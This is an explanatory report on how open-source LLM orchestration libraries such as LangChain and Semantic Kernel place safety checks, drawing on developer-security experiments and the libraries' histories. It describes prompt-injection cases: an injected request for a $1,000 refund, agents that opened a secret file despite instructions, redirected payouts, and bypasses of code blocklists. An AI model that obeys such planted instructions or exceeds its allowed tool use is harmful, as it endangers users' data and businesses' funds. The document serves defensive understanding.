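# Open-source orchestration libraries and the safety checks in LLM applications

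## What orchestration libraries do and where safety checks fit

An orchestration library, also called a framework, is code that connects a large language model to prompts, data, tools and other models. LangChain, LlamaIndex, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen are well-known open-source examples, and companies use them to build customer-service chatbots, document search and office assistants. The people or companies that maintain a library decide how it behaves when a developer specifies nothing, including safety behavior such as whether a program checks what a user types or pauses before it spends money.

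### Language models, tools and agents

A large language model continues a text, called the prompt, by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. In a commercial application, the prompt usually combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any other material the program adds. Much of that material comes from retrieval, in which the program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. This lets the model answer from a shop's returns policy, for example.

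To let a model act outside the conversation, the application developer supplies a list of functions, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request for the program to run one of those functions with particular arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. LangChain, the company behind the library of that name, defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from the term because their models do not control the sequence of steps.

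A developer can write that loop by hand, but a library saves the work of translating between providers' formats, parsing tool calls, storing conversations and searching documents. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of open-source agent frameworks on GitHub at more than 100. The paper describes LangChain as a set of modular components for building agents. LlamaIndex focuses on retrieval, AutoGen on conversations among several agents, and Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft project, on integration with enterprise software.

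### One refund request

Suppose a furniture retailer builds a support agent that reads customer tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. (*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar chatbot, with retrieval for general questions and tools for returns and cancellations.) A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The retailer's program passes the ticket to the library, which assembles a prompt and sends it to the model provider. The model returns a tool call for `look_up_order`. The library runs that function and sends the order record to the model, which returns a second call, `issue_refund`, with an order number and an amount. The library runs that function too, and the customer gets a message saying the refund is on its way.

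The model provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests and to prioritise the developer's instructions over any that appear in the data. It can also offer a moderation service, a separate classifier that flags hate speech, harassment or violence. The training's effectiveness varies widely between models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which malicious text requested an unauthorised tool call and presented it as part of the user's task. Flagship models attempted the call in 19% of trials on average, and cheaper models, which suit high-volume support work, did so in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for one flagship to 100% for the small model gpt-4o-mini. The provider also doesn't know whether the retailer owes this customer money.

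The library's maintainers can provide places in the loop where checks can run, along with some ready-made checks. They are also responsible for how their own code handles the model's output. The application developer, who chooses the agent's tools and writes the refund function, is responsible for the business rules. *Design Patterns* suggests limiting the model to one customer's data during a session, so that nobody can persuade the agent to process a return on another customer's order.

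The user can confirm an action or notice a mistake, but in a refund dispute the user may be the attacker. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticises developers for leaving security to vague prompts or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks. It proposes giving developers hardened, ready-made tools so they don't have to become security experts.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

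Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. In a direct injection, a user types the text into the application. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000. In an indirect injection, an attacker plants the text somewhere the program will later read it, such as a web page or the delivery notes of an order.

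Prompt injection has no known fix. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing it with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and attackers used to enter commands into web forms that fed these queries. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent division between instructions and data, because everything in the prompt is text to continue. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with real authority that an outsider can steer, and advises developers to use ordinary, predictable code to limit what the system can do.

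Content safety concerns harmful or private text, such as abuse, dangerous advice or a leaked card number. Execution safety concerns harmful actions or code, such as a refund to the wrong account, a deleted file or a malicious command. Microsoft argues that once a model has tools, prompt injection becomes an execution risk as well as a content issue.

An agent can take an unsafe action even when its final answer looks safe. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked agents on four frameworks to summarise a status report. The agents also had a tool for reading a secret file and were told not to use it unnecessarily. Crude injections failed, but when the malicious text presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, the agents on LangChain, its companion library LangGraph and the assistant framework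 OpenClaw opened it. None of the three printed the secret in its answer, so a filter on the final text would not have caught them. The experiment used gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, so it doesn't show how often a stronger model would open the file.

Maintainers can ship content checks nearly ready to use, because a credit card number has the same format in every application. LangChain, for example, includes a detector for card numbers, email addresses and a few other kinds of personal data. But whether a $400 refund is legitimate depends on the retailer's records. For such questions, a library can offer little more than a place for the developer's own rule or a pause for a human to decide.

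A library's own code can also contain security flaws. Finders and maintainers usually register these as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), entries in a public catalogue that are identified by year and number. For example, CVE-2026-26030 is a flaw in Semantic Kernel that Microsoft found and fixed. It exposed agents that used one search feature in its default configuration. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical. The catalogue is a poor guide to missing guardrails, because a library that leaves a check to the developer is working as designed. Mellafe Zuvic, who criticises such designs, does not claim a CVE for any of them.

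### Where a guardrail could sit

A guardrail is a check in the program that inspects, changes or blocks a model's input, output or tool call. The refund agent has six natural places for a guardrail. The table's right-hand column is based on the least code that works in the current version of LangChain.

| Point in the loop | What a guardrail could do there | With minimum code |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Flag abuse, off-topic requests or likely injections in the ticket | Empty |
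| Retrieved text | Screen documents for planted instructions before they enter the prompt | Empty |
| Model output | Remove private or offensive text from the reply | Empty |
| Tool arguments | Compare the order, amount and destination with the retailer's records | Tool name and argument format only |
| Tool results | Strip card numbers or planted instructions from the order record | Empty |
| Human approval | Hold large refunds until an employee decides | Empty |

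`create_agent`, which LangChain describes as the standard way to build agents in version 1.0, needs only a model and, for an agent that acts, a list of tools. Most developers would add a system prompt. They can add guardrails as middleware, which is code attached to fixed points in the agent's loop. Supermodel Tools' *create_agent()* reproduces the source code, in which the middleware list is empty by default. The loop does stop after 9,999 steps by default, a limit that LangChain advises developers to lower in production.

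For tool arguments, the library confirms that a tool called `issue_refund` exists and will normally reject an amount that is not a number, but it does not check whether this customer should get this amount. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents, and found that each has a fixed set of tools but no default rule about the values passed to them. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's normal process for running tools carried out a call redirecting payouts to an attacker's account. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, a library for teams of agents, by running LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. They add that none of these libraries claims to be an authorization system. Both works promote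 a remedy, Mellafe Zuvic's own tool and the approach of Dantuluri and Sundi's employer, so the remedies call for more caution than the findings about defaults, which anyone can look up.

"Empty" in the table describes only the library's part of the application. The provider's training still applies, and the developer may have written `issue_refund` to reject any sum above what the customer paid. A survey of library settings would not show that check. A sentence in the system prompt forbidding large refunds is weaker protection. The agents that opened the secret file did so despite an instruction of this kind.

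Even with a check in place, a checkpoint may not help much, and some checks are much easier to get past than others. *Design Patterns* points out that an attacker can get past a classifier that decides whether a ticket is about furniture by putting a real question about sofas in front of a malicious request, because the classifier gives one verdict on the whole message. Lists of forbidden phrases work badly because an attack can be reworded endlessly. A check on tool arguments is more reliable, since it can compare the proposed refund with records that the attacker cannot edit. Mellafe Zuvic's tool checks whether the requested tool is on a list of permitted tools, whether values such as the destination account are on an approved list, and whether the amount is under a ceiling. For payments, it also requires a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. But an early prototype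 let through a payment whose amount was "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it.

Human approval suits the refund agent well, and OpenAI's guide recommends it for large refunds. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* documentation, the developer has to add the feature and name the tools it covers, and can restrict it to calls above a chosen amount. Approval can work even when the model fails. In another test by Lazer and colleagues, the LangChain agent adopted an injected instruction to delete a directory, but the approval step stopped the deletion before any command reached the machine.

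### Libraries as safety infrastructure: a hypothesis

A library may influence which of these checkpoints developers use through its defaults, documentation and experimental labels. Defaults apply wherever developers leave a setting alone, so an opt-in check protects only the applications whose developers knew about it and turned it on. Developers also copy sample code, so a documentation page that shows a refund tool with an approval step will probably lead to more approval steps than a page that mentions them under "advanced". Maintainers label a component experimental to warn that it is unstable, unsupported or unsafe for production. That label may steer developers away from a dangerous feature or from a useful guardrail.

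This suggests the hypothesis that a few orchestration libraries serve as de facto safety infrastructure, because their defaults, documentation and labels largely determine which safety checks ordinary applications contain. Microsoft describes frameworks as a shared foundation in which a single vulnerability carries systemic risk. This supports the hypothesis only in part, since it shows that flaws spread through shared code, not that developers fail to add the checks a library lacks. The history of SQL injection is stronger evidence. David C attributes its decline, after a decade of breaches, to better defaults and better approaches. But the maintainers of database software had a complete fix to build in, and nobody has one for prompt injection.

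If the hypothesis is right, similar applications built on different libraries should have different checks, in line with each library's defaults. When maintainers turn a check on by default, most applications should gain it at the next upgrade and keep it. In experiments, developers randomly assigned to different libraries or different versions of the documentation should write different code. The hypothesis would be weaker if developers added much the same checks whichever library they used, if they switched off safe defaults as soon as these got in the way, or if most working protection turned out to be in the provider's service or the retailer's own payment system.

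This kind of evidence is about whether developers use a safety check, which is easily confused with whether a library offers one or whether it works. Researchers can find out whether a library offers a check by reading its code and documentation, whether developers use it by examining real applications, and whether it works by testing it with attacks.

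## Experiments on how libraries and documentation affect developers' security choices

Security researchers have run the kind of experiment needed to test this hypothesis, but on other software. They gave programmers the same task, varied the library, the documentation or the instructions, and checked the resulting code. The experiments described here involved Android apps, encryption, password storage and small web programs. None used an LLM orchestration library, so any conclusion drawn from them about LangChain or Semantic Kernel is an inference.

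A developer may write safe code because the library's defaults are safe, because the documentation shows how, or because somebody asked for security. Maintainers control the defaults and most of the documentation but have little influence over what employers ask for.

### Documentation and sample code

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how documentation affects Android developers' security choices. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the same experiment in a magazine article. The 54 participants, most of them students, added four features to a location-tracking app. Each feature had at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that also worked. For example, participants could store a user's password where only the app could read it or where other apps could too.

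The researchers assigned each participant to use the official Android documentation, the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, two books, or a free choice of sources. They did not mention security to the participants. Everyone worked on the same platform with the same defaults, so the differences between groups come from the information sources.

| Source of information | Working solutions | Secure among working solutions |
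|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |

The groups were nearly equal in size, and participants with the official documentation wrote as many working, secure solutions as those with Stack Overflow. Among the rest, those with the official documentation usually had no working solution, while those with Stack Overflow often had working but insecure code.

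A developer in a real job would keep looking, perhaps on Stack Overflow. Everyone in the free-choice group opened the official documentation, but as time ran out they often pasted code from Stack Overflow. Participants opened 41 relevant threads on the site, 20 of which contained ready-to-use code. Ten of those 20 offered only insecure code, and just three of the ten discussed the risk. Acar and colleagues recommend that official documentation include more secure code for developers to copy.

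The experiment was small and allowed only 20 to 30 minutes per task. It still supports the idea that sample code matters more than warnings in prose, since several participants used a snippet they knew was unsafe.

### Libraries that make the choice for the developer

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) compares whole libraries. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a library offers to programmers.) The researchers recruited 256 Python developers from GitHub and assigned each to one of five encryption libraries. The task description said the app's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices hacked, so every participant had a reason to think about security.

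PyCrypto, the most popular of the five libraries, left the developer to choose an encryption method and its settings. If the developer didn't specify a mode of operation, PyCrypto used an insecure one. Keyczar, PyNaCl and part of cryptography.io made most of these choices for the developer.

Compared with PyCrypto, the odds that a working solution was secure were about 25 times higher with Keyczar, 19 times higher with cryptography.io and 11 times higher with PyNaCl. The estimates are imprecise; Keyczar's 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 95, because its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Keyczar was also so hard to use that the odds of getting a working solution were a tenth of PyCrypto's. One participant left a message in the code telling Keyczar's maintainers that their documentation was bad.

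The libraries differed in both design and documentation, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete encryption method, and nine of them cited blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. A library that offered no choice of method would have prevented that mistake, but better official examples might have prevented it too.

The results for cryptography.io come closer to isolating the effect of library design. Its simple layer requires no security decisions from the developer, while its lower layer, which the maintainers named "hazmat", requires many. Participants did well on the tasks that the simple layer covered and poorly on those that required the lower one. The tasks also differed, so design may not fully explain the gap.

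Participants also wrote insecure code when their library lacked a feature they needed. Keyczar and PyNaCl had no support for storing encryption keys safely, so participants had to devise their own method, which was often insecure. No participant using any of the five libraries wrote a secure check of a website's certificate, a task that three of the libraries did not directly support. Similarly, an orchestration library could have a good default filter for card numbers but no check on the refund function. Developers may not notice such gaps. In a fifth of the tasks, the participant believed that insecure code was secure.

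The dropout rate is the main weakness of this experiment. Of 1,571 people who agreed to take part, only 256 supplied usable results, and those who had to use Keyczar or the fifth library, M2Crypto, were especially likely to quit. The people who stayed may have been more skilled or more patient.

Other experiments support the finding that a library's design affects security. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested 129 developers on 22 Python APIs. The developers reasoned less accurately about APIs with "blindspots", security pitfalls that are easy to miss. An earlier experiment with 109 developers found the same for Java APIs.

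A library can also warn developers when they make a security mistake. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) added warnings and advice to PyCrypto and tested them with 53 participants. Of those who received a warning, 73% improved their insecure code. Adding warnings is easier than changing a default, and existing programs keep working.

### Opt-in protection and explicit requests

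Most guardrails in orchestration libraries are opt-in, as was the protection tested in a series of experiments on password storage. A website should store a hash of each password together with a salt, never the password in plain text. A hash is the output of a one-way calculation, and a salt is a random value that gives identical passwords different hashes.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration page of a social network. Half used Spring, a Java framework with a ready-made password encoder. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has none, so they had to write the protection themselves or find another library. The researchers explicitly asked half of each group to store passwords securely. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina,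 Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students.

None of the 20 students who received no request stored passwords securely, although ten had Spring's encoder available. Among those who received the request, seven of ten succeeded with Spring and five of ten with JSF. All seven successful Spring solutions scored 6 out of 7 for security because of the encoder's default settings, while the JSF solutions ranged from 2 to 6. With so few students, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.20 after correction for multiple tests). Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* that a later experiment in the series found significant effects of both the framework and the request.

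Spring's encoder therefore seems to have helped students who were already trying to protect passwords, but did not prompt anyone else to try. The same may be true of LangChain's optional middleware.

None of the studies in this series tested a safe default. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework that protected passwords unless the developer turned the protection off, and found none. They suspect it would be hard for a framework to stop developers from storing text unprotected. The nearest evidence is Finifter and Wagner's comparison of nine teams that had built the same web application in a contest. According to Naiakshina and colleagues' account of it, the frameworks' automatic features prevented vulnerabilities in general, but not insecure password storage. The sample was small, and the teams were not randomly assigned to safe or unsafe defaults.

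Students in a laboratory may care less about security than employees do. Of the 28 students who left passwords unprotected, 15 said that they would have protected them for a real employer. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 43 freelancers, hired for what looked like a real job by researchers posing as a start-up. As before, asking for security had a significant effect, but the researchers detected no effect from doubling the pay from €100 to €200. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with freelancers who knew it was a study. Five of the 21 who were not asked for security submitted secure code, compared with 15 of the 22 who were asked.

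An explicit request had a large effect on both students and freelancers, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. An employer who asks for a limit on refunds may do more than a library that offers one. But seven of the 22 freelancers failed even after a request, so developers who care about security still need tools that are hard to misuse.

### PyTorch's change to a safe default

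PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for building and training neural networks. Its `torch.load` function, which opens saved models, used to rely by default on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a November 2024 notice to developers, explains that a pickle file can import and run arbitrary functions. Opening a malicious model file could therefore run an attacker's code.

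Users could already avoid this by setting `weights_only=True`, which makes PyTorch load only tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model) and a few other simple types, and import nothing while it reads the file. The maintainers began warning of the change in version 2.4 and made this restricted mode the default in version 2.6. In the release announcement, they called the change an important security improvement and acknowledged that it was not backward compatible.

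Saved models that contained custom Python classes stopped loading. For example, a file for FastSAM, an image-segmentation model, failed to load because it stored a class that wasn't on PyTorch's list of permitted classes. Users could inspect the class and add it to the list, which PyTorch lets them do for a single load, or they could set `weights_only=False`, which removes the protection entirely. The error message describes both options and warns against turning the protection off for files from untrusted sources.

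Some developers took the broader option of turning the protection off. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, GitHub user ahmetozer27 proposed adding `weights_only=False` to get past the error, and vviitani-amd proposed the same for fairseq, a toolkit for language and speech models, so that it would keep working as before. When a widely used project accepts such a change, everyone who loads models through it gets the old behavior back, often without knowing. These individual cases don't show what share of projects turned the protection off.

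A new default also doesn't protect people who don't upgrade. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a developer who could not move to PyTorch 2.6 tried to copy its security changes into the older version and got a series of errors. Someone replied that the vulnerability mattered only for people who loaded untrusted models.

PyTorch's maintainers could use a general rule because most model files need only numbers and a few simple types. An orchestration library could apply a similar rule to its own saved files, but not to business decisions such as refunds.

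### When a coding assistant writes the code

Coding assistants now write much of the code that developers used to write by hand or copy from Stack Overflow. They might add a check that a hurried developer would forget, or repeat an unsafe pattern thousands of times.

Yardim and colleagues repeated the password experiment between February and June 2024 with 80 freelancers, all of whom could use an assistant. The researchers gave one group of 20 no further instruction, asked a second to use an AI tool, a third to store passwords securely, and a fourth to do both. The table shows how many people in each group stored passwords as plain text in their first submission.

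| | No request for security | Request for security |
|---|---|---|
| No request to use AI | 15 | 3 |
| Request to use AI | 17 | 6 |

The request for security mattered far more than the request to use AI. In the group that received both requests, people who used an assistant wrote more secure code than those who didn't. Because participants chose whether to use one, the result may partly reflect other differences between users and non-users.

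In a smaller laboratory study of 21 students in 2023, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a hash function designed for passwords, to a student who had asked about something else. The student used the rest of the answer but left bcrypt out. Two other students tried to install a bcrypt library, ran into errors and asked ChatGPT for a method without extra libraries. It gave them SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash that makes stolen passwords easier to guess. Developers may similarly give up on a guardrail that requires a separate package, although this study did not involve guardrails.

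These assistants are now old, and a current one may hash passwords without being asked. The same caution applies to two 2026 papers on code that models wrote entirely on their own.

In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and early 2025 to write complete Chrome extensions. Chrome's extension framework separates code that touches web pages from code with access to cookies and browsing history. Developers have to check the messages that pass between the two, much as agent developers have to check tool arguments. Depending on the model, between 18% and 50% of the extensions contained a vulnerability. The rate reached 83% for extensions that handled logins and 78% for those that managed cookies.

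The models made these mistakes even though they were told to make the extension work "correctly and securely". That instruction may still have helped, since there was no comparison group without it. Liu and colleagues based their 140 prompts on extensions with known vulnerabilities, which probably raised the rates. They used automated analysis to find risky data flows but didn't test whether an attacker could exploit them. Their averages only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 49%, but o3-mini averaged 29%, the same as the simpler GPT-4o.

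*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python tasks, some of them for web applications. The vast majority of the programs contained a vulnerability of high or critical severity. The result is a poor estimate of everyday error rates, because the tasks came from a collection designed to provoke such errors and the study used GPT-4o, one of the tested tools, to search for six of the 12 types of weakness.

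One of their examples shows that an opt-in safety feature helps only if the model writing the code uses it. The task was to return an image whose name appears in a web address. The program from IBM's watsonx called `send_from_directory`, a function in the web framework Flask that keeps requests inside one folder. Gemini's program could have used the same function but instead opened whatever path the visitor supplied, which could expose other files on the server.

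Neither paper tests whether assistants copy a library's insecure examples, because neither varied the documentation available to the models. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad code in a model's training data, comes closer to testing this. Morkonda and colleagues cite work by Cotroneo and colleagues showing that even a small amount of planted code can make a model much more likely to write vulnerable programs. An insecure example in popular documentation could plausibly have a similar effect without an attacker, since developers copy it into public code used to train later models. A direct test would have an assistant build the same refund agent with each of two versions of a library's documentation, only one of which includes an approval step in its sample code.

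## LangChain and Semantic Kernel: marking risky or unfinished code as experimental

None of the experiments on defaults and documentation tested the effect of labeling code "experimental", so the evidence about these labels comes from the history of the libraries that use them. LangChain's maintainers applied the label mainly to dangerous code, while Microsoft applied it in Semantic Kernel to code that was likely to change, including the library's main safety feature.

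### LangChain's package for risky code

Early versions of LangChain had components that ran Python code written by a model. One of them, PALChain, solved word problems, such as how many pets three people own, by having the model write a short program and then running it. Another was an agent that answered questions about a table of data by writing and running code that used the Python library pandas. Anyone who could steer the model with a prompt injection might therefore be able to run commands on the application's server.

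On July 31, 2023, LangChain moved every component that had raised a CVE into a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, which developers had to install deliberately. In the announcement, *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, LangChain (2023) explained that a model could produce unsafe output by mistake or because of an attack, and that a maturing library should separate the uses with security concerns from the rest. The company had also been slow to accept some experimental features and hoped that the split would let it add new ones faster.

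The package also took in everything from LangChain's older experimental module, whether or not the code was dangerous. LangChain's code history shows that the maintainers added a security warning to the package's front page on August 29, four weeks after the launch. The next day they added a data anonymizer, which put a tool for protecting personal data in the same package as agents that could run any Python code. A company that banned the package because of its CVEs would also have lost the anonymizer.

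### Why lists of forbidden code failed

LangChain tried to fix the first flaw in PALChain, CVE-2023-36258, by inspecting the model's program before running it and rejecting certain dangerous operations. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reports that the check did not forbid Python's `import` statement, which loads other code, so an attacker could still run arbitrary code. The maintainers fixed that too, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) describes another bypass, from February 2024, that used special attributes Python attaches to its objects. Version 0.0.52 of the package blocked this second bypass. Both bypasses scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

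Python gives a program many ways to reach the same function. Every object links to its class, for instance, and a program can follow such links to seemingly unrelated parts of the language. A list of forbidden code therefore works only if the maintainers think of every route, because an attacker can use any they miss.

Semantic Kernel had the same problem. In the search feature affected by CVE-2026-26030, the library turned the model's search terms into a short piece of Python and checked it against a list of forbidden names. Microsoft's researchers found a way around the list, and Microsoft (2026) calls such lists "inherently fragile" in languages like Python. The fix mainly uses lists of what is permitted, such as comparisons, arithmetic and a few safe functions. Like PyTorch's list of permitted classes, it blocks anything the maintainers did not think of.

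A hotel search can work with a short list of permitted operations because it only has to compare a city's name with a record. The pandas agent needs much more of Python to be useful. A short list of permitted operations might also have been enough for PALChain, since word problems mostly need arithmetic, but its maintainers kept adding to a list of forbidden code instead.

For code that needs most of Python, the usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach the application's files or passwords. *langchain-experimental@0.0.49 vulnerabilities*, from the security company Snyk, states in its entry on the February 2024 flaw that LangChain had clearly documented the code as risky and that the correct remedy is to run it in a sandbox. The same entry lists an upgrade to version 0.0.52 as the fix. A developer who reads only that line and upgrades would get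 a longer list of forbidden code but no sandbox.

A sandbox can also have flaws. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs the model's code in an isolated cloud environment. Its maintainers accidentally let the model call a function that copied files from that environment to the computer running the application. Microsoft reports this vulnerability as CVE-2026-25592. The maintainers fixed it by preventing the model from calling the function and restricting where the function could write files.

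### The `allow_dangerous_code` setting

In June 2024 LangChain's maintainers stopped relying on the list alone. Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* made PALChain and the agents for data tables fail with an error unless the developer set `allow_dangerous_code=True`. (A REPL is an interactive Python interpreter.) Yurtsev wanted to make it obvious that some of these agents ran Python. A developer who wants staff to ask questions about a sales spreadsheet may not realise that the model will answer by running code.

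PALChain still inspected the code the model generated, but the new documentation warned that this would not deter sophisticated attackers and could not replace a proper sandbox. It told developers not to use the class on untrusted input, and to ask their security team about sandboxing before using it.

The missing opt-in has its own CVE. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step" and scores it 7.8. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes it to an incomplete fix for the February flaw. The CVE catalogue rarely lists a missing safeguard like this. Because the listed flaw is the missing opt-in, version 0.0.61 counts as fixed for adding the setting, even though the model's code runs just as before once a developer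 sets the argument to `True`.

The opt-in probably protects developers who did not know what the agent did. It also leaves a distinctive phrase in the program that a colleague or an automated tool can search for. Its weakness is that the error message includes the setting that makes the error go away. Changing an argument is much faster than building a sandbox, and some PyTorch users chose the quicker option when they faced a similar error. By contrast, the PyCrypto warnings that Gorski and colleagues tested pointed developers to safer code they could use straight away.

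### Semantic Kernel's compiler warning

Semantic Kernel applies its experimental label through the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. In .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages, maintainers can mark a feature with the Experimental attribute. Any program that uses the feature then won't compile until the developer suppresses a numbered warning, such as SKEXP0001. Microsoft's *ExperimentalAttribute* explains that the message is technically a warning so that developers can suppress it, but the compiler treats it as an error. The standard text describes the feature as "for evaluation purposes only" and subject to change or removal.

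Microsoft's general .NET documentation describes suppressing the warning as a way to "express consent", and gives each feature its own number so that consent to one does not extend to another. Semantic Kernel has followed this rule less strictly. In early 2024, one number covered all of its memory connectors. The sample code in Microsoft's *Experimental Features in Semantic Kernel* suppresses two numbers for a whole project, so a colleague who later uses another feature with one of those numbers gets no warning. The label is also weaker in other languages. Python has no built-in equivalent, and maintainers may use an ordinary warning that appears while the program runs.

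The same page tells developers to expect sudden code changes, limited support, unstable behavior and incomplete documentation. It does not mention security. A Semantic Kernel feature with the label can be harmless, and removing the label does not mean the feature is safe to use carelessly.

### Ten months of experimental filters

Semantic Kernel's main place for guardrails is filters, which are code the developer writes and the library runs before and after it handles a prompt or function call, much like LangChain's middleware. In the refund agent, a filter could inspect a call to `issue_refund` and stop it.

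Microsoft introduced filters in early 2024 to replace an older mechanism called events. Microsoft's *Marked Kernel events as deprecated in favor of filters* shows that, during the transition, events were obsolete while filters were still experimental, so developers who wanted to check prompts through the library had to rely on either a deprecated feature or an unfinished one.

Microsoft's introductory sample on responsible AI already used a filter that replaced a credit card number with asterisks before the prompt went to the model. The filter also added a sentence in capital letters forbidding sexism, racism and other bias. That sentence was only an instruction to the model, while the masking was a real check, though it worked only if the developer had named the value `card_number`.

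The warning about changes proved accurate. Microsoft's *Using Filters in Semantic Kernel* (2024) explains that in April 2024 the company renamed both existing types of filter and redesigned how developers write them. Anyone who had written a guardrail in January therefore had to rewrite it. The redesign added support for asynchronous operations, such as waiting for an answer from a database, which a check on refunds would probably need. Microsoft also added a third type of filter for functions that the model calls automatically.

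Filters were still experimental in May, when Systenics AI's *The new prompt filter in Semantic Kernel* (2024) recommended one for catching malicious use and censoring sensitive information. Microsoft declared them ready for general use on November 21, after about ten months as experimental features. Microsoft's *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024) presents them as a way to build in responsible AI practices "from the ground up". NewReleases' *microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.29.0*, release notes from the same month, shows that the maintainers also removed the experimental label from new classes for function calling, so some of the code that lets a model act became officially stable at about the same time as the code that checks its actions.

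It is hard to tell whether the label kept developers from using filters. Developers did use other labelled code in production. When Microsoft removed the label from a set of core plugins in May 2025, it cited their "stable usage in production environments". Developers willing to use those plugins could have used filters too, but a company with a rule against experimental code would have had to do without filters or put its checks inside each function.

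Losing the experimental label does not mean that a feature has passed a security review. In *Graduate XXX feature*, GitHub user a2425rdl reproduces Semantic Kernel's checklist for removing the label, which requires sample code, logging, complete documentation and no serious open issues. A known vulnerability would presumably count as a serious issue, but the checklist does not include a search for vulnerabilities. Microsoft may review security elsewhere.

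Stable filters also did not give developers a ready-made rule for deciding whether a tool call should go ahead. In a March 2026 feature request on GitHub, a user complained that every team still wrote its own logic for this inside a filter, and asked for a standard way to plug in rules based on who is calling, what the call affects and how risky it is.

### What an experimental label tells developers

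An experimental label can warn that code will change or that it is dangerous, and can also make the developer responsible for what happens. LangChain and Microsoft both used the label, but with different emphasis.

| Label or setting | What the developer has to do | Main warning |
|---|---|---|
| `langchain_experimental` | Install a separate package | The code may be dangerous or unfinished |
| `allow_dangerous_code=True` | Set it when creating the agent or chain | The code can run anything the model writes |
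| Semantic Kernel's Experimental attribute | Suppress a numbered warning | The feature may change or disappear |

Using "experimental" for both risky and unfinished code can confuse developers. A .NET developer who suppresses several Semantic Kernel warnings and never has a problem learns that "experimental" means some extra work at the next upgrade, and might then read the name `langchain_experimental` the same way. `allow_dangerous_code` is harder to misread because its name includes the word "dangerous".

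LangChain's *Updated security policy*, from 2024, announced a program that paid outside researchers for finding vulnerabilities, but excluded `langchain-experimental`. The company would publish reports about that package without paying for them. The policy also excluded the tools in LangChain's main packages, because the company held developers responsible for the security of their tools. LangChain would usually refuse to pay for flaws in code that already had a security notice.

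LangChain had a good reason to limit bounties for components that carried a warning notice. Without some such rule, it might have had to pay for reports of intended behavior, such as a Python interpreter running Python code. But the rule also gave researchers less reason to examine the riskiest code, because they were unlikely to be paid for finding flaws in a component once the maintainers had added a notice warning developers about it.

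Developers also can't assume that code without a warning is safe. LangChain cautions on the package's page that a component without a security notice may still need precautions. Code outside the package can have serious flaws too, such as one disclosed in 2025 in how LangChain's core library saves and reloads objects.

### Did the label reduce exposure?

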